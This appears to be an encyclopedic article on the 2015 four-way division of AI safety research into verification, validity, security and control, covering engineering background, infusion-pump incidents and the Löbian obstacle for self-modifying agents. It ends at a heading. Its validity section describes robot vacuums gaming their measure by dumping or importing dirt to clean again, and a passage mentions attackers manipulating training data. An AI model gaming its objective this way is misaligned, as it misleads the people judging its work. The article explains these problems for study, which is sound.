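# Verification, validity, security and control: the 2015 four-way division of AI safety problems and the schemes that followed it

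## Where the four words come from in engineering

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident or misuse. In 2015 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark divided much of that research into four areas: verification, validity, security and control. Researchers have since proposed other divisions, several of which cut across these four. All four words are older than the field. Software engineers had argued for decades over what "verification" and "validity" meant. "Security" came from the people who protect computers against intruders, and "control" came from both the mathematics of regulating machines and the study of people who supervise them.

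### Requirements, tests and proofs

A requirement is something that a system must do or a condition that it must meet. The word is used for two different documents. James Collofello (1988), in *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, distinguished an informal account of what users need from a specification, which refines those needs into terms that the product has to satisfy. Engineers can check a system against the specification, which is written as ψ (psi) in formulas.

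Barry Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, described three grades of precision in specifications. Ordinary prose takes no training to write but leads to misunderstandings. A standardized format lets a program check for some inconsistencies, though a term like "mode" can still go undefined. Mathematical notation removes nearly all the ambiguity but requires time and expertise. Boehm also quoted complaints from his students' term papers about projects in the Los Angeles area. One complaint was about a specification full of phrases like "appropriate response", which nobody could test.

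Even a testable specification can be incomplete. UC Irvine's course slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) give a sample specification for train doors, which must lock and stay closed at a ground speed of 1 mph or more and open at 0 mph. Both criteria are easy to test, but neither covers a train moving at half a mile per hour.

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. Most programs have far too many possible inputs to try them all, and as Collofello pointed out, the tester also needs some independent way of knowing the right answer for each one. Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1969 that testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent. Boehm reported a comparison of techniques on a set of programs containing 28 known errors. The most successful technique, testing the different paths through the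 code, found 18 of them, while testing the branches found 6.

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification on every input, including untested ones. In the best-known method, which *Program Verification* traces back to reports by Goldstine and von Neumann, the engineer attaches assertions to points in the program, each describing a relation that must hold among the variables whenever execution reaches that point. The engineer then proves, for every stretch of code between two points, that if the first assertion holds before the code runs, the second holds afterward. For example, an infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and an assertion at the top of its program's main loop might be that the volume delivered plus the volume remaining equals the volume loaded. If that holds at the start and each pass through the loop preserves it,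 it holds after any number of passes.

The proof gives the engineer a conditional statement, φ → ψ. Here φ (phi) is the environment assumption, meaning whatever the proof takes for granted about the world, such as that each turn of the motor moves a known volume and that the tube has no kink. When φ is false, the proof is still valid but no longer protects anyone. Collofello cites a more basic reservation from the testing researcher William Howden, who held that there is no absolute proof of correctness, only proof that one description of a product is equivalent to another. If the specification misstates what the users want, a program that matches it will be wrong in the same way. Boehm was also cautious, citing errors that other researchers had found in published program proofs. Software that checks proofs has since dealt with much of that problem, but it doesn't address Howden's point.

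### Two questions about one pump

*Software Verification and Validation* (Wallace and Fujii, 1989) says that checking software against its requirements became a separate discipline after the expensive loss of a Mariner spacecraft. The spacecraft's booster rocket had steered by the wrong radar data because a programmer misused a hyphen. In response, the US Air Force required independent review of the guidance software for all later mission-critical launches.

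Boehm gave the discipline its most durable formulation. He published *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* in 1979 and returned to the subject in a 1984 article with almost the same title. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the 1984 version with the two questions that engineers still quote. Verification asks "am I building the product right?" and validation asks "am I building the right product?" (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote "validity" where engineers write "validation".)

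The answers can be very different for the same pump. Suppose its instructions call for 28.8 milliliters an hour and it delivers that rate every hour, accurate to three decimal places. The answer to the first question is yes, but if the patient needed 1.2 milliliters an hour, the pump is delivering a lethal overdose.

Those figures come from a real case. ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) reconstructs the death of a 43-year-old cancer patient who in 2006 received four days' worth of a chemotherapy drug in four hours. The nurse who set up the pump did not divide the daily volume by 24 to get the hourly one. The pharmacy label seemed to confirm the result because it displayed the daily figure prominently, with the hourly figure after it in parentheses. The next morning, staff found the wrong rate in the pump's data history, and the pump had apparently run as programmed.

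ISMP Canada considered the pump's design as well as the user's mistake. The pump accepted a rate 24 times too high, and its review screen repeated the numbers entered without calculating how long the infusion would last, which would have shown four hours instead of four days. ISMP Canada recommended that manufacturers redesign such pumps to block excessive rates. This is a validation finding, because a pump can meet its specification in full and still be the wrong pump for a busy clinic where nurses do arithmetic between other tasks.

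"Key bounce", a software fault described in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), was a verification failure. It made a pump occasionally register one keystroke as several, so that a single zero became a double zero even though the nurse had entered the right number. No sensible specification permits that, and an engineer with the specification could in principle find the fault without knowing anything about medicine, whereas finding the flaw in the Canadian case required knowing how nurses work.

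The distinction is clear in examples, but the official definitions blur it. According to UC Irvine's slides, Boehm's 1984 article formally defined validation as evaluating finished software "to ensure compliance with software requirements", which sounds much more like his first question than his second. Similarly, the chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* documents that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, first defines validation as confirming that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use, then explains in a note that this means showing that the system meets its safety requirements specification. Under that note, a pump that correctly follows a bad specification passes validation. The IEEE (2004) standard on verification and validation separates conformity to requirements from fitness for the software's intended use, as Boehm's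 questions do. AI safety researchers mostly inherited the meaning in Boehm's questions.

The same chapter points out that engineers have no word for software that meets its specification but acts badly in circumstances the specification doesn't mention, and that no choice of definition quite fills this gap. The creeping train is an example. Specifications can also contradict one another, as they did for the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost because of a mix-up over units. According to NASA's *SWE-055*, a page of the agency's software handbook, the file at fault supplied data in English units, as the requirements specified, while the interface documentation called for metric units. Whether the file would have passed verification therefore depends on which document the checker used.

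### Security and the intelligent adversary

Computer security deals with deliberate attacks rather than the accidents discussed so far. Attackers want the system to fail, or to work for them instead of its owner. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Ross Anderson and Roger Needham contrasted ordinary programming, which has to cope with Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will, with programming against an opponent who picks the most damaging error and the worst moment for it. Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, added that the adversary does this "again and again".

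The difference between accidents and deliberate attacks changes what counts as a good design. One large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip. A machine could then check the PIN without contacting the bank. A criminal with a card-encoding device changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money. The encryption had worked, but the bank had failed to tie the PIN to the account. Random damage to a magnetic strip would almost never produce another customer's valid account number, so a designer thinking only of accidents could have ignored the possibility, but a thief can make it happen on purpose.

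Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what the attacker can do, and which parts of the system the defenders trust. In Anderson and Needham's example, Alice wants to communicate with Bob over a network that belongs to Charlie. Charlie can read and alter any message but cannot break the encryption, and both Alice and Bob trust a server called Sam. Anderson and Needham justified giving Charlie so much power by citing satellite television, where pirates had replaced a chip inside the decoder with one that blocked the broadcaster's order to disable a non-paying customer's card. A threat model plays much the same part in security as φ plays in a proof. A system that is secure against Charlie as described can still fail if he bribes Sam.

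Security in this sense means preventing intentional manipulation by someone not authorized to do it. The American Hospital Association (2015) relayed an FDA alert that an intruder on a hospital's network could take control of Hospira's Symbiq infusion system and change the dose. The FDA knew of no such attack in a health care setting but urged hospitals to move to other pumps. The danger to the patient is still a wrong number in the rate field, whether it comes from a nurse's slip, a bouncing key or an intruder on the network. A limit on the rate might catch all three, but the remedies otherwise have little in common, and repairing the keypad would not keep an intruder out.

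These categories overlap, since many security holes are verification or validation failures that an attacker found first. Anderson and Needham noted that in surveys of banking systems and utility meters, most real security failures came from opportunists exploiting blunders in design and management, and few came from broken ciphers.

### Two meanings of control

In control engineering, control means feedback. A controller measures some quantity y, compares it with a target r, and acts on the difference e = r − y. The simplest rule makes the corrective action proportional to the error, u = K·e, where K sets how strongly the controller reacts. If K is small, the system corrects slowly, and if K is large and the sensor is slow, it can overshoot in one direction and then the other. A home thermostat uses a cruder rule, switching the heating on below one temperature and off above another. An ordinary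 infusion pump may regulate its own flow by feedback, but it does not measure the patient. An insulin pump coupled to a glucose sensor does measure the patient, so its feedback loop includes the patient's body.

Control in this sense requires no person once the target is set. The word's other meaning concerns who directs the machine and who can stop it. Automation researchers call a human "in the loop" when the machine cannot take a consequential step until someone approves it, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself but someone watches and can step in. For example, a nurse is in the loop if a drug pump waits for the nurse to confirm each change of dose, and on the loop if the pump adjusts the dose itself while the nurse watches and can stop it.

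Neither arrangement guarantees much on its own. The Canadian clinic required a second nurse to check the pump's settings. The second nurse, who was on the way to another task and could not find a calculator, did the calculation mentally and on a scrap of paper, and confirmed the fatal rate. The FDA has also described pumps that display warnings so often that users come to ignore them. The same difficulty arises in debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats took up the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s. A person who approves targets from a screen, with a few seconds for each and no independent information, is formally in the loop. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude such cases by requiring enough time, understanding and authority to make refusal a real possibility, though how much is enough remains in dispute.

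### Systems that learn

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Training adjusts a system's internal numbers, called parameters, until it scores well on some measure. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, the measure is a reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about. Training pushes the agent toward behavior that produces a high total reward. A drug-dosing agent, for example, might receive one point for every minute a patient's blood pressure stays within a chosen range. Distributional shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the system meets in use, as when a hospital trains the dosing agent on records of adults and then uses it to treat a child.

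The older vocabulary fits such an agent poorly, because nobody wrote down most of what it does. In a conventional pump, a programmer coded each response, and a colleague can compare that code with the specification. With a trained agent, the developers write the reward function and the training program and choose the data, but the agent's behavior emerges from training, in millions or billions of parameters. They could verify the training program line by line and still not know what dose the agent will give a feverish child. Nor can they easily write the missing ψ, which would have to state the right dose for every condition a patient might be in. If they could state that, they would have had little need to train an agent. A trained system's specification therefore leaves most cases uncovered, whereas the train-door specification missed only a small range between two speeds.

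Partial specifications are still possible. A hospital can require that no command exceed a maximum rate, whatever the network computes, and a few lines of conventional code can enforce the limit. That limit would have protected the patient in the Canadian case, but not a patient who needed half the usual dose and received the full dose.

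## The 2015 document and its four questions

### From a call to arms to an open letter

AI researchers had proposed hard limits of this kind two decades before the 2015 document. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a software agent whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90 percent. The agent obeys by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. Weld and Etzioni proposed a constraint called "dont-disturb", which specifies a condition the agent must never make false, such as every file being either on the disk or on a backup tape. The agent's planning program tests each action against the constraint before adding it to a plan. Deleting a file with no backup fails the test, so the program has to copy the file first or find another way to free the space. If it can do neither, the agent refuses the order.

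They could guarantee this only for an agent with complete and correct information, in a world that only the agent changes. They ended the paper, subtitled "a call to arms", by asking how to weaken those assumptions. They also warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) quoted this warning 21 years later in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

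The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Etzioni as a member. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the members doubted people would lose control of intelligent systems on any large scale, and that one subgroup wanted to tell the public so. The members still asked for research on verifying the range of behaviors of complex systems, on defenses against malware that can learn and reason, and on smooth transitions between automated reasoning and human control. These topics resemble three of the four later categories (verification, security and control), though nobody had yet put the categories in one list.

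The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, held a private conference in San Juan from January 2 to 5, 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organizers admitted no press and did not share anyone's statements without permission, but they published many of the slides. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, told the meeting that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view since the panel, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. He suggested building in provable constraints on a system's behavior, but noted that new or unpredictable environments are a problem for such proofs.

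Three participants drafted the list of research priorities that followed the conference: Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and coauthor of the standard AI textbook; Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute. In a footnote to the January 23 draft, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), they credited János Kramár and Richard Mallah with major input and thanked many others for feedback, including Horvitz, Selman, AAAI president Tom Dietterich and DeepMind cofounder Demis Hassabis.

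The Future of Life Institute attached the list to an open letter, which it published shortly after the conference. Future of Humanity Institute staff soon reported that the letter had more than 5,000 signatories and that Elon Musk had agreed to fund a $10 million research grant program. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter that winter, again under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Stephen Hawking, as well as Weld and Etzioni. The signatures are poor evidence of support for the four-way division, because the four categories appear only in the attachment. The letter itself is about a page long and is a general call for AI systems that do what people want.

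The article in the same issue of the magazine differs slightly from the January draft but keeps the four definitions. A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, adds many more topics. In it, Future of Life Institute staff encouraged potential grantees to propose others.

### The four definitions

Russell and colleagues split their short-term priorities into economics, law and ethics, and computer science. Verification, validity, security and control belong to the computer science part. Its aim is what they called "robust" AI, meaning systems that dependably do what people want. They presented the four as separate areas of research, each dealing with a different way a system can fail to perform as desired.

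| Category | The problem | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a system has certain desired formal properties | "Did I build the system right?" |
| Validity | Ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviors or consequences | "Did I build the right system?" |
| Security | Preventing intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties | None in the article; "How can I prevent unauthorized access?" in the survey |
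| Control | Making sure that people can still meaningfully direct a system once it is running | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" |

The first two questions are Boehm's, put in the past tense. The survey's security question is narrower than the definition, because an attacker can manipulate a system without gaining access to it. For example, someone can post misleading pages on the public web, knowing that a company will train on them. The control question is about repairing a system after something has gone wrong under one of the other headings.

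### What a proof could cover in 2015

The leading example of verification was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and hardware. *seL4*, by Klein and colleagues, reported a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C match an abstract specification. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct. These assumptions make up seL4's φ, and Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the proof, warns that faults can still occur in what is assumed. The group finished the original proof in 2009. Its *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* describes a later extension of the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, which means users no longer have to trust the compiler.

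Russell and colleagues wanted AI systems to run on foundations like the seL4 kernel. A drug-dosing agent on seL4 has a kernel that won't crash, but the agent can still choose the wrong dose.

They therefore hoped to verify the design of the AI system as well, one component at a time. Suppose a delivery robot's position estimate is never off by more than 10 centimeters, and its route planner keeps the robot at least 40 centimeters from every wall as long as the estimate is that accurate. The estimator's guarantee satisfies the assumption in the planner's proof, so the two proofs combine into a proof about the whole robot. This works for systems with separate modules, like the agents in Russell's textbook, where one part predicts, another estimates the state of the world and another chooses actions. A single large neural network trained to do the whole job has no comparable parts to verify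 separately. Even for modular agents, Russell and colleagues conceded that the field lacked the formal algebra to define and compare the possible designs.

The environment was a harder problem because a robot's designer knows its surroundings only in part, whereas a proof about ordinary software refers to a fixed and known model of the machine that runs it. One approach is to prove that the system acts correctly given what it believes. For example, an engineer might prove that a car brakes whenever its vision system reports a pedestrian. This theorem is useful, but it doesn't cover pedestrians the vision system misses.

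Designers who don't know the environment in advance often let the system learn about it, and that makes proof harder still. Learning theory does offer guarantees, known as "probably approximately correct" bounds. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learned rule will err on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. In the simplest version, the learner chooses among N candidate rules and finds one that fits every training example. The guarantee then holds if the number of examples, m, satisfies

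m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each, which was small even in 2015, can take 2 to the power of 32 million different settings, so ln N is about 22 million. With 99 percent confidence, the formula requires about 2.2 billion examples for an error rate of 1 percent, and about 22 trillion for one error in a million. Networks often perform well after training on far fewer examples, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they will, which is why Russell and colleagues described the necessary sample sizes as prohibitive.

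The conditions are also unrealistic. The bound assumes that training examples and new cases are independent draws from the same source, so it gives no guarantee under distributional shift. It also limits only the overall error rate. A dosing agent with an error rate of 1 percent could be wrong about every feverish child if such children make up no more than 1 percent of cases. Comparable results for reinforcement learning mostly covered simple agents that could observe everything relevant and did not interact with other agents.

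Russell and colleagues mentioned a more modest option, "partial programs", in which the designer fixes some of the structure of the agent's behavior and learning fills in the rest, much as a hard limit on the infusion rate constrains a dosing agent. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* went further and suggested that good software engineering standards might do more for large AI systems than formal proof. The concern was bugs that ordinary testing tends to miss, such as a counter that overflows only after a very long run, or a fault that disappears whenever a programmer runs the code in a debugger.

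### Validity: how a verified system still fails

The account of validity is logically central to the 2015 document. Russell and colleagues started from the form of a verification theorem for an agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behavior satisfies requirements ψ. Such a theorem rules out only the case in which φ is true and ψ is false, so the proof is compatible with everything else that might go wrong.

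Russell and Norvig (2010) gave a small example of such a theorem in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*. Their robot vacuum has two squares to clean and earns a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps. It sucks up the dirt if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. They claimed that no agent can expect to score higher, provided that clean squares stay clean, sucking always works and the robot's sensors are accurate, and they left the proof as an exercise. If each move loses a point, the robot does badly because it keeps moving after both squares are clean, and an agent that stops at that point does better.

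Now suppose that dust settles again after the robot has stopped. The assumption that clean squares stay clean is false, so φ fails. The robot sits idle while the floor gets dirty, so ψ fails too. The proof is still sound, but it doesn't apply to this room because it only showed that ψ holds when φ does.

A false assumption can also do harm while the system satisfies ψ. Suppose the designer assumed that every small object on the floor is dirt, and the robot vacuums up an earring. The floor is clean, as ψ requires. If φ had been true, satisfying ψ would have done no harm. An engineer could equally blame ψ, since a better requirement would have required the robot to leave jewelry alone. Whether the fault lies in φ or ψ depends partly on whether the designer wrote the condition as an assumption or a requirement.

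Finally, φ can be true and ψ wrong. Russell and colleagues illustrated this with a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It sucks up the dirt, dumps it on the floor and sucks it up again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the floor starts with 200 grams of evenly spread dirt, the robot collects 100 grams an hour, and a shift lasts eight hours. One robot cleans the floor in two hours and stops. Another instantly scatters the dirt evenly over the floor each time it finishes cleaning, except the last.

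| Measure over one shift | Robot that stops | Robot that dumps |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected | 200 g | 800 g |
| Average share of the floor that is clean | 87.5% | 50% |
| Share of the floor that is clean at the end | 100% | 100% |

The dumping robot is four times as good by the stated requirement. An owner who inspects the floor only at the end of the shift can't tell the two robots apart. The owner has to measure cleanliness throughout the shift, as Russell and colleagues recommended when they wrote that the requirement should concern the floor rather than the dirt collected.

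The weight of dirt collected is a bad measure of a cleaning robot's performance, but a tempting one. Russell and Norvig pointed out in the 1995 edition of *Artificial Intelligence* that weighing the dirt takes less effort than judging how clean the floor is. The robot in their example brought in a load of dirt each morning so that it could clean it up. Average cleanliness is also an incomplete measure, because a robot that does a mediocre job all day can score the same as one that cleans energetically and takes long breaks, as they observed in 2010.

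The damage a faulty measure does also depends on what the system can do, so a requirement that has worked for years can become dangerous when the system gains a new ability. In *The Vacuum World*, a simulation on a University of Washington course site, the robot gets 100 points for each piece of dirt inside it at the end. It loses a point for every step, and 1,000 points if it doesn't return to its starting square. Dumping dirt and collecting it again would gain the robot nothing, because each piece counts only once, and the simulation has no dumping action anyway. But if someone added an action for knocking over potted plants, the same rule would reward the robot for spilling soil and cleaning it up.

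Russell and colleagues argued that nobody can verify the specification itself. As Howden had held for ordinary programs, a proof only connects one description to another, and "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition for ψ to match. A designer could write a definition, ψ*, and prove that any behavior satisfying ψ also satisfies ψ*, but would still have to ask whether ψ* is what people want. Designers can catch many specification errors by testing, for example by simulating the robot and watching what it does, but testing can miss others.

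A designer also has to decide what good behavior means before specifying it. Russell and colleagues treated this as an ethical question with an engineering side. They cited Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's argument that it matters how much computation a moral standard requires, because a car about to crash can't use a rule that takes a minute to evaluate. The ψ in the system may therefore be a deliberate approximation of what its designers believe is right.

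Validity is defined for systems that meet their formal requirements, but the robot that stops while dust settles violates ψ. The definition fits this robot only if the formal requirement is the whole conditional, φ → ψ, which the idle robot meets because the conditional is true whenever φ is false.

### Attackers, bugs and trust

The short-term material on security mostly covers conventional computer security. Russell and colleagues expected AI systems in critical roles to make up a growing part of the "attack surface", the set of points where an intruder can try to get in. They also expected attackers to use AI. Defenders could use it to detect intrusions, analyze malware and search programs for exploitable flaws.

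At the lowest level, Russell and colleagues tied security closely to verification. One of their examples was Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library that became public in 2014. Because the programmers had left out a check on message length, a computer could send a server a short message labeled as much longer, and the server would send back the message plus whatever lay next to it in memory, which sometimes included passwords. They also pointed to SAFE, a project of the US military research agency DARPA to build hardware and software that block whole classes of such errors. They added that such projects can't remove every flaw, since verification is only as strong as the assumptions behind the specification.

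They also foresaw a problem of trust between systems. A self-driving car might receive a warning from another car of ice around the next bend. Believing every warning would let a prankster stop traffic, but ignoring them all would lose useful information. Russell and colleagues suggested research on reputation, in which a system gives more weight to sources that have proved reliable. This helps against faulty sensors, but less against an attacker who sends accurate reports for months so that the system will believe one false one.

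This list omits attacks on the learning process. Later the same year, Dietterich and Horvitz noted in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015) that adversaries could change a system's behavior by manipulating its training data or its encoded preferences.

### Handing over the controls

Control gets the least space of the four questions. Russell and colleagues wrote that for some safety-critical systems, especially vehicles and weapons, it may be desirable to keep a human in the loop, on the loop or in some similar position. They considered automated cars a good test-bed, because a car that drives itself most of the time must sometimes return control to a person.

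That transfer is difficult largely because a person who hasn't been watching closely doesn't know what is going on and may decide badly. The quality of the automation has little to do with it. Dietterich and Horvitz noted that investigators had linked airline accidents to misunderstandings as pilots took over from autopilots. At 30 meters a second, a driver who needs eight seconds to look up and understand the road travels 240 meters before reacting. Dietterich and Horvitz proposed that the system predict when it will need a human and supply the critical information in advance. Russell and colleagues also asked how a team of people and machines should allocate scarce human attention to the decisions that most deserve it.

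Autonomous weapons raise concerns about responsibility as much as about reaction time. In the January draft, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark asked how to fit these weapons into the chain of command so that "responsibility and liability be distributed". In the published article, they asked how to keep both with specific human actors. The later wording is much more demanding, because a military could satisfy the earlier one by distributing responsibility so widely that nobody bears any.

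None of this quite matches the question "can I fix it?", which is about a system that someone built wrong. A system that needs to hand over control may be working as designed but have reached the limit of what it can do. The document discusses repair mainly in its long-term part.

### Where the four overlap and what they miss

For a system with a complete written specification, verification and validity together cover every possible failure. If the assumptions φ were true and the system violated the requirements ψ, then the code or the proof was faulty, which is a verification failure. Any other bad outcome is compatible with a correct proof and counts as a validity failure. This includes attacks, because an intruder must exploit a bug, make φ false by tampering with hardware that the proof assumes is sound, or take advantage of something that ψ permits.

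Security and control therefore overlap with verification and validity. Whether a failure belongs to security depends on who caused it, and whether it belongs to control depends on whether people could still step in. Heartbleed was both a programming error and a security hole. In the false ice warning example, the car brakes exactly as specified, so verification has succeeded. But the specification wrongly let the car trust every sender, which is a validity failure, and someone exploited that on purpose, which is a security failure. If the driver had no time to override the brakes, it was a control failure too. The overlap does little harm if the categories serve as a checklist, but it would spoil a count of accidents by type.

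Russell and colleagues warned that their examples of research were not exhaustive, and they never described the four areas as mutually exclusive.

In October 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz published a list of five classes of risk: bugs, cyberattacks, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem of systems that take instructions too literally, shared autonomy between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. The first four correspond closely to verification, security, validity and control. This agreement is weaker evidence for the four-way division than it looks, since both men had given feedback on the earlier document. They also discussed systems that meet unforeseen situations under bugs, whereas Russell and colleagues would call that a false φ and classify it under validity.

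Their fifth class, economic effects, falls outside the four categories, and Russell and colleagues covered it in a separate part of their document. The four categories also omit deliberate misuse by a system's rightful owner, which is more troublesome. The definition of security covers only unauthorized parties, but a government that turns its own autonomous weapons on its citizens is authorized. The weapons may also meet their specification, behave just as their operators wish and stop on command. Russell and colleagues asked whether such weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists, but they did so under law and ethics.

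## What the four categories covered for advanced systems

The second half of the 2015 document concerns hypothetical systems that would learn from experience as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues did not forecast when such systems would arrive. They argued that a more than negligible chance was enough to justify research, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. They also argued that confident dismissals have a poor record. For example, Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

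The four categories stay the same for advanced systems, but many of the problems in them are new. A very capable system could interfere with things its designers rely on, including its own code, its reward signal and its off switch.

### Verification: systems that rewrite themselves

Some of the long-term work on verification continues the short-term work. Bug-free kernels become more valuable as the systems running on them become more powerful, and so do methods for combining proofs about components. The new problem is verifying a system that modifies itself or builds its successor, possibly many times in a row. A proof about the first version doesn't cover the tenth unless each version checks the next.

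The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was already studying that check. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares pointed out that an agent can't check a smarter successor by predicting everything it will do, because an agent that could do so would already be as smart as the successor. The agent has to judge the successor more generally, by how it reasons. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the argument one would like an agent to make, which is that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons in much the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. But an agent that relies on formal proof can't establish the first premise, that its own reasoning is sound.

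Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, explained the difficulty using a machine that may act only after it has proved a certain sentence. Suppose the machine controls a valve at a chemical plant, and the sentence, A, is "opening the valve is safe". Its proofs use a formal system S, a fixed set of axioms and rules that covers ordinary arithmetic. The machine wants to hand the valve over to a faster replacement that also uses S and obeys the same rule. It knows the replacement will open the valve only if S proves A. To conclude that the replacement will open the valve only when that is safe, it must also prove that if S proves A, then A is true. This is written □A → A, where □A means "S proves A".

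The machine might try to prove this for every sentence at once, including "0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to the claim that S never proves 0 = 1, which means that S is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof, because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The machine might then try to prove □A → A for the valve alone. Here it runs into a theorem by the logician Martin Löb:

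□(□A → A) → □A

This means that S can prove "if S proves A, then A is true" only if S also proves A. As *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) recounts, Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. The theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps:

1. Suppose S proves □A → A. Form a new system, T, by adding to S the axiom that A is false.
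2. T proves that S does not prove A, because if S did, A would be true.
3. If S does not prove A, then adding the axiom that A is false creates no contradiction. T can follow this reasoning as well, so T proves that T is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. T therefore contains a contradiction.
5. T is only S plus the axiom that A is false, so S must prove A.

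The machine can therefore guarantee its replacement's judgment about the valve only if it could already prove, without the replacement, that opening the valve is safe. It has no such guarantee for decisions it can't work out in advance, which are the ones the better reasoner was meant to handle. This is true even if the replacement is flawless and S is sound, because S can't prove its own soundness.

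Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had drawn attention to this problem in 2013, and researchers call it the Löbian obstacle. One obvious repair is to have the machine check each finished proof line by line, but that doesn't help it approve a successor that hasn't produced any proofs yet. Another is to let the machine act on "S proves A" as well as on A itself. Weaver showed that this works in the simplest cases but fails in others. For example, a machine that needs a plan to be safe at every future minute may prove that, for each minute, S has a proof of safety at that minute, and still be unable to conclude that the plan is always safe.

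Weaver proposed adding a notion, "assertible", which means roughly that a statement has a perfect justification. The enlarged system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and if the original axioms are true, it never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. However, it cannot in general infer A from "A is assertible", so designers would have to let the machine act on assertibility instead of truth.

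The successor could instead use a weaker system, since *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* notes that a mathematical system can prove the soundness of weaker ones. But then each generation trusts less mathematics than the one before. According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest repairs lead to contradictions, while weaker repairs can produce an agent that puts a task off forever because it always trusts its successors to do it.

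*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* makes a more radical objection. Any agent that acts on its own proofs must already believe, outside the formal system, that the system is sound, and it can extend the same belief to anyone else's proofs in that system. This restores trust, and human mathematicians seem to do much the same, but it abandons the original aim of proving the successor trustworthy. Adding the belief to S as an axiom doesn't help, because the resulting stronger system can't prove its own soundness.

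Later work moved from proof to probabilistic reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein warned that many of the same difficulties carried over to early probabilistic logics. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) were more hopeful, citing Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They studied when an agent that chooses actions by expected value has no incentive to rewrite itself. In their most informative theorem, the agent knows which rule it will use to decide later but not what it will do, and it still sees no advantage in modifying itself.

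The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each modification must change the agent's response to only one situation and must not trigger another modification. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be before it knows the choice, which Demski and colleagues compared to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They called their results sketches and could only conjecture about agents with limited computing power. Even a complete theorem of this type would show only that an agent keeps its decision rule, without showing that the rule is safe.

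The obstacle blocks a proof that everything the successor proves is true, but it doesn't block a proof that the successor never opens the valve more than halfway, if a few lines of code that the successor can't alter enforce that limit. MIRI also acknowledged that real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs.

A proof about a design also has to apply to the physical machine. Soares and Fallenstein described an evolutionary search program that had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features the engineers considered relevant would never have produced that solution. Russell and colleagues wanted a general theory connecting formal specifications to physical states,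 partly so that designers could prove that a system will not take certain kinds of action.

### Validity: goals that nobody can write out

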